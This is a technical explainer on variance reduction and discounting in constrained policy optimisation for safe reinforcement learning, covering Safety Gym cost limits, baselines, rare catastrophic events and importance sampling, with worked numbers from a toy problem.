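# Variance reduction and discounting in constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning

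## Cost constraints and policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harmful or forbidden events. The aim is to find the most rewarding behaviour whose expected total cost stays under a limit. Constrained policy optimisation methods do this by changing the agent's behaviour in small steps, estimating the direction of each step from the agent's recorded experience. Over long episodes the estimate for cost is very noisy, because one action among a thousand usually has little effect on the total and the rest is due to chance. Variance reduction makes such an estimate steadier without collecting more data. A common way to do this is discounting, which gives late costs less weight than early ones, but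 it also changes the quantity the agent learns to keep low.

### The constrained problem

At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes these probabilities, and $\pi_\theta$ denotes the resulting policy. An episode is one run of $T$ steps from a starting state, and its trajectory, $\tau$, is the full record of its states and actions.

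*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes an example task in which a simulated robot drives to a marked spot on a plane, and the spot moves elsewhere when the robot arrives. The state consists of sensor readings. For the simplest robot, an action is a pair of motor commands, one to turn and one to move forwards or backwards. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the spot and a bonus for reaching it. Circular hazards lie on the ground, and each step inside one incurs a cost of 1.

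A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred cost whenever it left a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred massive costs with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5. Setting a limit on cost avoids the search for the right coefficient, but someone still has to write a cost function that captures the harm.

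A Markov decision process is the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards taken together. Adding costs and limits gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the usual reference. With one cost, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the cost limit. Policies that respect the limit are feasible. Several kinds of cost can each have a limit of their own, or the designer can fold them into a single one, as Ray and colleagues do.

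The standard CMDP limits the expected cost, so single episodes may exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 satisfies a limit of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times that limit. Some researchers therefore constrain the cost of the worst few per cent of episodes instead.

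### Three ways to add up cost

"Expected total cost" has three common readings, and the same number $d$ means something different under each.

| Criterion | Expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ | What $d$ limits |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right]$ | Cost per episode |
| Discounted | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right]$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$ | Weighted cost, counted from the start |
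| Average | $\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right]$ | Cost per step in the long run |

Episodic cost is the undiscounted sum of the costs at each step, so a collision at step 900 counts as much as one at step 9. This criterion makes sense only if the episode ends.

Discounted cost multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which keeps the sum finite even if the process never stops. The discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum for a process that continues with probability $\gamma$ after each step. Such a process lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 for $\gamma = 0.995$. Costs well beyond that range add little to the discounted sum.

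Average cost weights every step equally over an infinite horizon, so the costs incurred in any finite initial period don't affect it. A policy with a constant cost of 0.025 per step has a total cost of 25 over a 1,000-step episode, a discounted cost of 2.5 with $\gamma = 0.99$, and an average cost of 0.025.

### Why samples are enough

To reduce cost by adjusting $\theta$, an algorithm needs the cost gradient, $\nabla_\theta J_C$. This looks out of reach at first, because the expected cost depends on how the environment responds to the agent, and the agent has no formula for that. The way round it takes only a few lines. Let $C(\tau)$ be the total cost of trajectory $\tau$, with or without discounting. The probability of the trajectory is

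$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla_\theta J_C = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,C(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,C(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain $\theta$. The gradients of the starting distribution and of the transition probabilities are zero. What remains is

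$$\nabla_\theta J_C = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,C(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The score of an action, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The agent can compute it from its own network. To estimate the cost gradient, the agent runs its policy, records the costs, multiplies each episode's cost by the sum of that episode's scores, and averages over episodes. This estimate is unbiased and does not require the transition probabilities.

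As a one-step example of the formula, suppose a robot cuts through a hazard with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, at a cost of 1, and otherwise takes a detour at no cost. The expected cost is $p$, and its true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. The score is $1-p$ for cutting through and $-p$ for the detour. With $p = 0.2$, the product of cost and score is 0.8 in a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 0.16, which equals $p(1-p)$, but no single run gives a value near 0.16. Variance reduction is meant to remove this noise.

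### Value, advantage and the policy gradient theorem

The formula above multiplies every score by the cost of the whole episode, including costs that came before the action. A better accounting needs three functions. The cost value $V_C(s)$ is the expected future cost from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q_C(s,a)$ is the expected future cost if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The cost advantage is the difference,

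$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s).$$

The cost advantage measures how much more future cost an action brings than the policy's average action in the same state. In the robot example, where $V_C$ is 0.2, the advantage of cutting through is 0.8 and that of the detour is $-0.2$. Advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. Unlike a positive reward advantage, a positive cost advantage is undesirable.

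These functions depend on the criterion in use. Under the discounted criterion with an infinite horizon, the state alone determines $V_C$, because the remaining horizon is the same at every step. Under the episodic criterion, the exact value function also depends on the time step. A robot beside a hazard at step 10 of 1,000 has far more cost ahead of it than the same robot in the same position at step 990.

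The policy gradient theorem states that

$$\nabla_\theta J_C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q_C(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

with $w_t = 1$ for episodic cost and $w_t = \gamma^t$ for discounted cost, where $Q_C$ uses the matching criterion. It follows from the trajectory formula because scores have mean zero in any given state: $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. Costs that the agent incurred before step $t$ are already fixed when it acts, so their product with the score averages out to nothing, and only future cost remains. For the same reason $A_C$ can take the place of $Q_C$ without changing the expectation. The average-cost version has the same shape. There the expectation weights states by how often the policy visits them in the long run, and $Q_C$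 measures the excess of future cost over the long-run average.

Replacing $c$ with $r$ throughout gives the reward gradient. Below, $g$ is the gradient of expected reward and $b$ is the gradient of expected cost.

### Two families of update

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price on cost. It looks for

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\nu\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi_\theta) - \nu\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_\theta)-d\bigr),$$

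where $\nu$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm alternates between two moves. It changes the policy along $g - \nu b$, towards more reward and less cost at the current price. Then it adjusts the price: $\nu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \nu + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$, with a learning rate $\alpha$. If the policy costs 35 against a limit of 25 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the price rises by 0.1. While cost stays under the limit the price falls, and at zero the agent pursues reward alone. Policies along the way may break the limit. As Achiam and colleagues point out, only the policy at convergence comes with a guarantee.

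Trust-region methods, such as the Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, recompute the trade-off between reward and cost at every step by solving a small constrained problem. Because the data come only from the current policy, $\pi_k$, the method estimates the cost of each candidate policy with a surrogate, which averages the cost advantages of the candidate's actions over the states that $\pi_k$ visited. The surrogate gives the correct change in cost to first order in the parameters, but it becomes unreliable as the two policies diverge. The method therefore considers only candidates within a trust region around $\pi_k$, defined by a bound on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Within that region, it picks the candidate with the best reward surrogate whose estimated cost stays within the limit. For small steps,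 the cost condition reduces to $J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0$, where $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the current policy, $d$ is the limit, $b$ is the gradient of the cost surrogate at $\theta_k$, and $\theta$ and $\theta_k$ are the parameters of the candidate and current policies.

Lagrangian and trust-region methods both use a batch of data to estimate the current policy's cost and the gradient of that cost. The cost estimate is a single number. Lagrangian methods use it to update the multiplier $\nu$, and trust-region methods use it to calculate how much more cost the constraint allows, $d - J_C(\pi_k)$. The gradient estimate $b$ is a vector with one entry for each network parameter. Errors in the cost estimate make the algorithm enforce the constraint too strictly or too loosely, while errors in the gradient estimate move the policy in the wrong direction.

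The Lagrange multiplier update and the policy gradient can discount costs differently. An implementation can sum each episode's recorded costs without discounting to update the multiplier, but discount future costs when computing the advantages for the gradient. The policy then follows the gradient of a different quantity from the episodic cost used to update the multiplier.

### The Safety Gym problem

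On 21 November 2019 OpenAI released OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for measuring progress in this field. It has 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks and two densities of obstacles. The environments report a cost at every step and leave the form of the constraint and the limit to the user. For their own experiments Ray and colleagues chose the episodic criterion for reward and cost alike:

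$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le 25.$$

Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and $c_t$ is 1 if anything unsafe happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A feasible policy may average up to 25 unsafe steps per episode, a cost rate of 0.025.

For the Point and Car robots, each update uses a batch of 30,000 steps, and training lasts ten million steps, or about 333 updates. For Doggo, each batch has 60,000 steps and training lasts a hundred million steps. A batch of 30,000 steps contains 30 episodes and therefore only 30 independent samples of episodic cost. The simulator also shuffles the positions of goals and hazards at the start of every episode, so the cost would vary between episodes even if the robot always acted in the same way.

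Achiam and colleagues had defined the constraint differently two years before. Their $J_C$ is the discounted sum, with $\gamma = 0.995$ in all their experiments. How much the discounting matters depends on episode length, which varies widely across their tasks. In the Gather tasks, the agent collects apples and avoids bombs. In the Circle tasks, it runs round a circle and must not leave a safe zone. The last column below is 0.995 raised to the power of the final step's index.

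| Task in Achiam and colleagues | Steps per episode | Limit $d$ | Weight of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 0.93 |
| Point-Circle | 50 to 65 | 5 | 0.78 to 0.73 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 0.08 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 0.007 |

In Point-Gather, the discounted and undiscounted sums of costs are nearly equal because the fifteen discount weights add up to about 14.5. In Humanoid-Circle, the thousand weights add up to only about 199, and a cost at the last step has less than a hundredth of the weight of the same cost at the first. Safety Gym's episodes are also a thousand steps long, and its limit applies to the undiscounted sum.

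If an algorithm computes its gradient from the discounted cost but takes its limit from Safety Gym, it trains on a different quantity from the one the limit applies to, which is the undiscounted cost of an episode. It is an open question whether the resulting policy still meets the limit, and whether the reduction in variance justifies the bias that discounting introduces.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the suite that most researchers now use, keeps both conventions. It is a rebuilt and extended version of Safety Gym, made partly because the original depends on a software library that has been unsupported since 2021, though its own code was last changed on 27 February 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The main constants are unchanged from Safety Gym. The documentation for the navigation task, *Goal*, gives a cut-off of 1,000 steps, and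 Ji and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 for every algorithm they test. Their batches for single robots are smaller, at 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes per update.

Ji and colleagues define cost in the CMDP as an infinite discounted sum, but they evaluate algorithms by episodic cost relative to 25. They estimate reward and cost advantages with $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives the thousandth step a weight of about 0.00004. In at least one of their algorithms, the multiplier responds to changes in episodic cost while the policy learns from discounted advantages.

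Tetteh and Fleming (2026) follow the same pattern. They use 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25 in all their tasks, define the constraint on the undiscounted total, and note that the implementations train their value functions on discounted targets. They also record a change in the cost signal that affects comparisons with results from 2019. In the navigation tasks, the cost at each step is now the sum of separate binary signals, one for each kind of violation. A robot that commits two kinds of violation at once can incur a cost of 2 in a single step where Safety Gym's experiments assigned 1, so the same limit of 25 can be somewhat stricter than before.

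## Why cost gradients are noisy, and unbiased ways to reduce the noise

The simplest estimate of the cost gradient multiplies the total cost by the sum of the scores. This estimate is very noisy over a thousand-step episode because most of the costs that multiply an action's score are unrelated to that action. Several corrections reduce the noise without changing the estimate's average, and in a toy problem we can calculate exactly how much each one helps.

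### One choice repeated a thousand times

Suppose a robot takes a risky action with probability $p = 0.025$ at each of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, and a safe one otherwise. The risky action has a cost of 1, the safe one has a cost of 0, and neither affects later steps. A single parameter $\theta$, the logit (log-odds) of the risky action, sets $p$ at every step. The expected episodic cost is $Tp = 25$, which is also Safety Gym's limit, and the true gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $Tp(1-p) = 24.375$.

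Let $x_t$ be 1 if the robot takes the risky action at step $t$ and 0 if it does not. The score at that step is $z_t = x_t - p$. If $N$ is the number of risky actions in the episode, the total cost is $N$, the scores add up to $N - 25$, and the simplest estimate is

$$\hat G = N\,(N-25).$$

An episode with 30 risky actions gives an estimate of $30 \times 5 = 150$, and one with 20 gives $20 \times (-5) = -100$. Both counts are ordinary, since $N$ has a standard deviation of 4.9. The two estimates average 25, which is close to the true gradient, but each is far from it. Nearly half of all episodes give a negative estimate.

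To find the variance, write $Y = N - 25$, so that $\hat G = 25Y + Y^2$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat G) = 625\operatorname{Var}(Y) + 50\,\mathbb{E}[Y^3] + \operatorname{Var}(Y^2) \approx 15{,}234 + 1{,}158 + 1{,}209 = 17{,}601,$$

using the standard moments of the binomial distribution. The standard deviation is about 133, more than five times the gradient. Averaging over a batch of 30 episodes divides it by $\sqrt{30}$, which leaves a standard error of 24.2. That is as large as the gradient itself, and roughly one batch in six would point the wrong way, so that a step meant to lower the cost would raise it.

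### How the noise grows with the episode

Substituting $x_k = p + z_k$ into the product of scores and costs splits the estimate into three parts:

$$\Bigl(\sum_t z_t\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k x_k\Bigr) = \sum_t z_t^2 \;+\; \sum_{t\ne k} z_t z_k \;+\; pT\sum_t z_t.$$

The sum of $z_t^2$ pairs each action with its own cost, and its average equals the gradient. The other terms average zero and add only noise. The products $z_t z_k$ pair each action with the random part of the cost at other steps. The last sum multiplies each score by 25, the cost that the robot would expect to incur whatever it did at step $t$.

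In long episodes, most of the variance comes from the background part, whose variance is $T^3p^3(1-p)$. The variance of the products $z_tz_k$ grows as $T^2$, and that of the squares as $T$. The standard deviation of the simplest estimate therefore grows as $T^{1.5}$. Since the gradient grows as $T$, the noise in one episode relative to the gradient grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

In practice, long episodes compare even worse, because a batch usually has a fixed number of steps, so longer episodes mean fewer episodes per batch. If the robot collects 30,000 steps, the standard error is 15% of the gradient with 300 episodes of 100 steps and 99% with 30 episodes of 1,000 steps.

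Much of this carries over to real tasks. Each score has mean zero given everything that came before it, so scores at different steps are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is proportional to $T$ as long as their typical size stays the same. If costs arrive at a steady rate, the total cost is also roughly proportional to $T$, and squaring it contributes the remaining factor of $T^2$. However, the gradient can grow faster than $T$ if one action changes the costs of all later steps, for instance by steering the robot into a region full of hazards. The relative noise then need not increase.

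The exact growth rate of the variance is hard to prove outside toy problems. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) studies REINFORCE, the simplest estimator, in a classical control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. Its upper and lower bounds on the variance scale the same way with every parameter except the horizon and the stability of the controlled system.

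Long episodes also increase the number of samples needed by methods that use no policy gradient. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) analyses an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities of a small CMDP and then computes a policy from them. The upper bound on the number of samples it needs to guarantee a given accuracy in both reward and cost grows with the cube of the horizon, apart from a logarithmic factor. A better algorithm or a sharper analysis might lower this bound. Adding constraints raises the bound much less than lengthening the horizon, since the number of constraints enters only through the logarithm.

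### Crediting actions only with later costs

By the policy gradient theorem, multiplying each score by only the costs from that step onwards, the cost-to-go, leaves the average unchanged. In the toy problem the estimate becomes

$$\hat G = \sum_t z_t \sum_{k\ge t} x_k = \sum_t z_t^2 + \sum_{t<k} z_t z_k + p\sum_t (T-t)\,z_t.$$

The background cost is now $p(T-t)$, which falls from 25 at the first step to almost nothing at the last. The three sums have variances of about 22, 297 and 5,086, and the correlation between the sum of squares and the background sum adds 579. The total variance is 5,984, which gives a standard deviation of 77 and a standard error of 14.1 over 30 episodes.

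Dropping past costs removes about two thirds of the variance, because the average of $(T-t)^2$ over an episode is a third of $T^2$. The growth is still cubic. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives a bound for GPOMDP, an estimator of this kind that also discounts. With discounting the bound stays finite however long the episode lasts. If the discount factor is set to 1 one line earlier in the derivation, the bound becomes

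$$\frac{\kappa R^2\,T^2(T+1)}{2n},$$

where $\kappa$ bounds the mean squared score, $R$ is the largest possible reward or cost per step, and $n$ is the number of episodes. For the toy problem it permits a standard deviation of about 3,500, some 45 times the real one, because it allows for the maximum cost at every step while the robot incurs a cost at only one step in forty. The bound gives the right growth rate here but is no guide to how many episodes a batch needs.

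### Baselines

Most of the remaining variance comes from the background cost, which the agent can subtract. A baseline $\beta(s_t)$ is any quantity that does not depend on the action $a_t$. Subtracting it from the cost that multiplies the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the subtracted term has expectation $\beta(s_t)$ times the mean score in state $s_t$, which is zero.

The proof assumes only that $\beta$ is fixed before the agent draws its action, so a baseline can depend on the time step, earlier states and the cost so far, but not on the action or anything that follows from it.

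In the toy problem, subtracting 25 from the total cost turns the estimate into $(N-25)^2$. The two episodes that gave 150 and $-100$ now both give 25. The variance falls to 1,209, the standard deviation to 35 and the standard error over 30 episodes to 6.3.

The average cost is close to the best constant but not quite equal to it. Let $C$ be the total cost and $S$ the sum of scores, which is a vector when the policy has many parameters. Since the baseline does not affect the mean of the estimate, minimising its variance means minimising $\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\beta)^2\lVert S\rVert^2\bigr]$. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) sets the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero and obtains

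$$\beta^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[C\,\lVert S\rVert^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert S\rVert^2\bigr]}.$$

This is an average of the cost that gives more weight to episodes with large scores. In the toy problem it is 25.95, and using it lowers the standard deviation only from 34.8 to 34.5.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on language agents that act over many steps, derives the plain mean by assuming that the score and the return are uncorrelated. Taken literally, this would make the gradient zero, because the score has mean zero. The assumption can still be a fair approximation when the noise is much larger than the signal.

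Baselines are a case of control variates, a standard method in statistics. The method estimates the mean of a noisy quantity $G$ by averaging $G - \beta Z$, where $Z$ is correlated with $G$ and has a known mean of zero. The variance is smallest at $\beta = \operatorname{Cov}(G,Z)/\operatorname{Var}(Z)$, which leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $G$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $G$ and $Z$. Here $Z$ is the sum of scores and the best $\beta$ is the optimal constant baseline. In the toy problem the correlation is 0.97, so subtracting this baseline removes 93% of the variance.

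Subtracting a constant works well for the total cost, whose expected value is the same at every step, but badly for the cost-to-go, whose expected value shrinks as the episode runs out. Subtracting 12.5 from the cost-to-go gives the gradient estimate a standard deviation of 40, slightly worse than subtracting 25 from the total cost. Subtracting the exact expectation, $V_C = p(T-t)$, lowers it to 18. Almost all of the remaining noise comes from chance at later steps. Replacing the sampled costs with exact advantages removes that noise too, because the advantage in this problem is $z_t$ and the estimate reduces to $\sum_t z_t^2$.

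| Quantity multiplying each score | Variance: own action | Variance: other steps | Variance: background | Standard deviation | Standard error, 30 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 22 | 1,187 | 16,392 | 133 | 24.2 |
| Cost-to-go | 22 | 297 | 5,665 | 77 | 14.1 |
| Cost-to-go minus 12.5 | 22 | 297 | 1,270 | 40 | 7.3 |
| Total cost minus 25 | 22 | 1,187 | 0 | 35 | 6.3 |
| Cost-to-go minus its expectation | 22 | 297 | 0 | 18 | 3.3 |
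| Exact advantage | 22 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The background column includes the correlation with the own-action part. All six estimators have the same mean, 24.375. One episode with exact advantages is as informative as 800 episodes with the simplest estimator. But no agent has exact advantages, and the learned cost critics that approximate them can introduce bias.

The usual baseline is the value function $V$. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, this is because $V$ and $Q$ are similar in size, so subtracting $V$ from $Q$ leaves only a small number to multiply the score. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2001) presents baselines as a complement to discounting that helps most when the discount factor is close to 1, which is the relevant case for a limit on undiscounted cost.

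A constrained problem needs a baseline for cost as well as one for reward, because even a good reward baseline does not reduce the noise in the cost gradient. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) estimate the reward and cost gradients separately from the same trajectories. For each gradient, they suggest averaging over several trajectories and subtracting the corresponding value function.

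Estimating the baseline from the same batch biases the gradient estimate slightly. If the agent subtracts the mean cost of its 30 episodes, that mean includes each episode's own cost, which depends on that episode's actions. The expected estimate is then 29/30 of the true gradient, or 23.6 instead of 24.4 in the toy problem. Subtracting the mean cost of the other 29 episodes instead removes the bias.

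### Baselines that depend on the action

A more ambitious control variate, $\phi(s,a)$, predicts the cost from the action as well as the state. Its product with the score no longer averages zero, so the estimator has to add the missing part back:

$$\bigl(\hat C_t - \phi(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\phi(s_t,a)\bigr],$$

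where $\hat C_t$ is the sampled cost-to-go. With a handful of possible actions the agent can compute the last term exactly by summing over them. With continuous actions it needs an approximation of its own, such as a $\phi$ that is linear in the action.

Several papers from 2017 and 2018 reported large gains from such baselines for reward gradients. To check how much these baselines could help, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of the gradient into three sources: the states the agent visits, the action it samples in each state, and everything that happens afterwards. Letting the baseline depend on the action reduces only the variance from sampling the action.

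In the toy problem, with the expected cost-to-go as baseline, the action accounts for 22 of the 319 units of variance, and chance events after it account for the other 297. Even a perfect action-dependent baseline would remove only the action's share, which would lower the standard deviation from 17.9 to 17.2.

Tucker and colleagues found much the same on a simulated humanoid when they used ordinary sampled returns. Randomness after the action contributed more variance than the choice of action, so even an ideal action-dependent baseline would barely have helped. Generalised advantage estimation suppresses some of that later randomness, and with it an ideal action-dependent baseline would have made a difference. However, the action-dependent baselines that their networks learned gave about the same variance as learned baselines that used only the state.

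That left the earlier gains unexplained, so Tucker and colleagues went through the published code. One method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main term of the estimator but not the correction term, which made the gradient biased. On two simulated robots, this biased version beat TRPO, a standard trust-region method without constraints, but Q-Prop did no better than TRPO once both terms were rescaled. A second method was reported to reduce variance by up to six orders of magnitude. Much of that reduction came from a poorly trained value function, and an ordinary state baseline achieved a comparable reduction. The second method's code also fitted the baseline to the same batch it then used for the gradient, which lets a flexible enough network memorise the batch and reduce the learning signal to zero. A third method lost its advantage over a state baseline once two serious faults in its code were corrected.

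The gains in reward were partly real, but they came from accepting bias in exchange for lower variance. This trade-off is more of a concern in a constrained problem, because bias in the cost gradient can distort the balance between reward and safety.

Standard benchmark tasks end after a fixed number of steps, yet most value networks do not take the time step as an input. Tucker and colleagues had the network predict an average reward per step, multiplied it by the discounted time remaining, and added an offset that depends on the state. This simpler change outperformed both TRPO and the unbiased action-dependent baselines. In the toy problem, likewise, making the baseline account for the time step reduces the standard deviation from 40 to 18.

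Action-dependent baselines are expected to help in one kind of task, where a single action, such as stepping off a cliff, can be disastrous. Many safety problems are of this kind. But the agent has to learn the baseline $\phi$ from experience, and it may have seen very few disasters.

### When the cost is rare

The robot in the toy problem takes about 750 risky actions in a batch of 30 episodes, so it has plenty of examples to learn from. Suppose instead that a catastrophe occurs in one episode in a hundred. The probability that a batch of 30 episodes contains none is $0.99^{30} = 0.74$. A ten-million-step run in Safety Gym has 333 updates, and only about 87 of the batches would contain a catastrophe. A batch with exactly one would give an estimated rate of 3.3%, more than three times the true rate.

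In the other batches, every recorded cost is zero. Without a baseline, the estimated cost gradient is exactly zero. With a baseline of 0.01, it is $-0.01$ times the average sum of scores, which is almost all noise. Averaged over such batches, this estimate is about 1% of the true gradient, so there is hardly any signal for a baseline to uncover by removing noise.

Exact advantages don't solve the problem either if the agent still has to sample its actions. In the toy problem, the relative standard error with exact advantages is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the expected number of risky actions in the batch. For $m = 750$, that is about 4%. If the risky action occurs only once in a hundred episodes, $m$ is 0.3 and the error is 183%. Measuring a catastrophe rate of 1% with a relative standard error of 10% takes 9,900 episodes, or 9.9 million steps, which is nearly all of that ten-million-step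 run.

Failures can be much rarer in real systems. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a baseline failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, it would take about 280,000 trial runs, on average, to observe a hundred failures.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the problem gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because a safer policy produces fewer of the events it needs to learn from. They also prove that if a fraction $\rho_B$ of the data is safety-critical and the rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average, setting the contributions of the uncritical data to zero leaves the mean unchanged and cannot increase the variance. If the squared contributions are also independent of whether the data are critical, the estimator that uses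 all the data has at least $1/\rho_B$ times the variance of the one that drops the uncritical contributions.

The second condition in effect assumes that uneventful data are as noisy per step as critical data. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. It is not true once the agent has a good baseline. With exact advantages in the toy problem, the 975 or so safe steps contribute 0.6 of the 24.4 units of gradient and almost none of the variance, so discarding them would leave the standard deviation at 4.7. Discarding uneventful data and subtracting a baseline therefore remove largely the same noise.

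It is also hard to decide what counts as critical. In an earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that the critical set for a driving policy needs near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on the contrast between the two. Their application trains the vehicles around the car under test rather than the car itself. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), training the manoeuvre decisions only on safety-critical data lets test vehicles encounter more rare events in less time.

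Other ways of searching for a policy may cope better with some kinds of rarity. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) trained an agent to choose a partner when most candidates would never cooperate and each episode gave at most one positive reward. Policy gradient methods performed worse as willing partners became scarcer, while an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their results, was unaffected. But an evolution strategy also needs the event to occur in the sampled episodes, so it could not use thirty episodes without a catastrophe to determine which of two policies is more dangerous.

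### Sampling the rare event more often

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common in the samples and corrects for this with weights. To estimate the average of $f(x)$ when $x$ has distribution $P$, we draw $x$ from another distribution $q$ and multiply each $f(x)$ by the weight $P(x)/q(x)$. The average of these weighted values is an unbiased estimate as long as $q$ can produce every $x$ for which $P(x)f(x)$ is not zero.

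*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) illustrates this with the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4. That probability is about 3 in 100,000, so almost all samples fall below 4 and add nothing to the estimate. If the samples are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 4, 2.3% of them exceed 4, and the weighted estimate has about 350 times less variance than the ordinary one.

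An engineer with a simulator can apply the same idea to the environment. *FIRE* (2022) trains a controller for a computing network in which servers seldom fail. Its simulator makes them fail more often, and the learning rule weights each transition by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) instead learns how to change the transition probabilities to make the rare event frequent.

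Suppose that the catastrophes above all come from one arrangement of hazards that appears in 1% of episodes, and that the engineer sets the simulator to produce it in 20%. Each catastrophe then has a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. The chance that 30 episodes contain no catastrophe falls from 74% to 0.1%, and the relative standard error of the estimated rate falls from 182% to 37%. The engineer has to know which arrangements are dangerous, which is often the hard part.

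*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related tactic, which is to replay the most extreme cost samples more often. This gets more training out of each rare event, but it also makes such events more frequent in the training data than in the world, which biases a gradient estimate unless weights correct for it. The tactic can't help until the first catastrophe has happened.

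Importance sampling becomes much harder when the sampler changes the agent's actions instead of the starting conditions. The weight of a trajectory is then a product of one ratio for every step:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{q(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If the robot in the toy problem doubles its probability of a risky action from 0.025 to 0.05, the mean squared ratio is only 1.013 per step, but it compounds to about 475,000 over 1,000 steps. Most episodes then have weights close to zero, and a few very large weights dominate the average.

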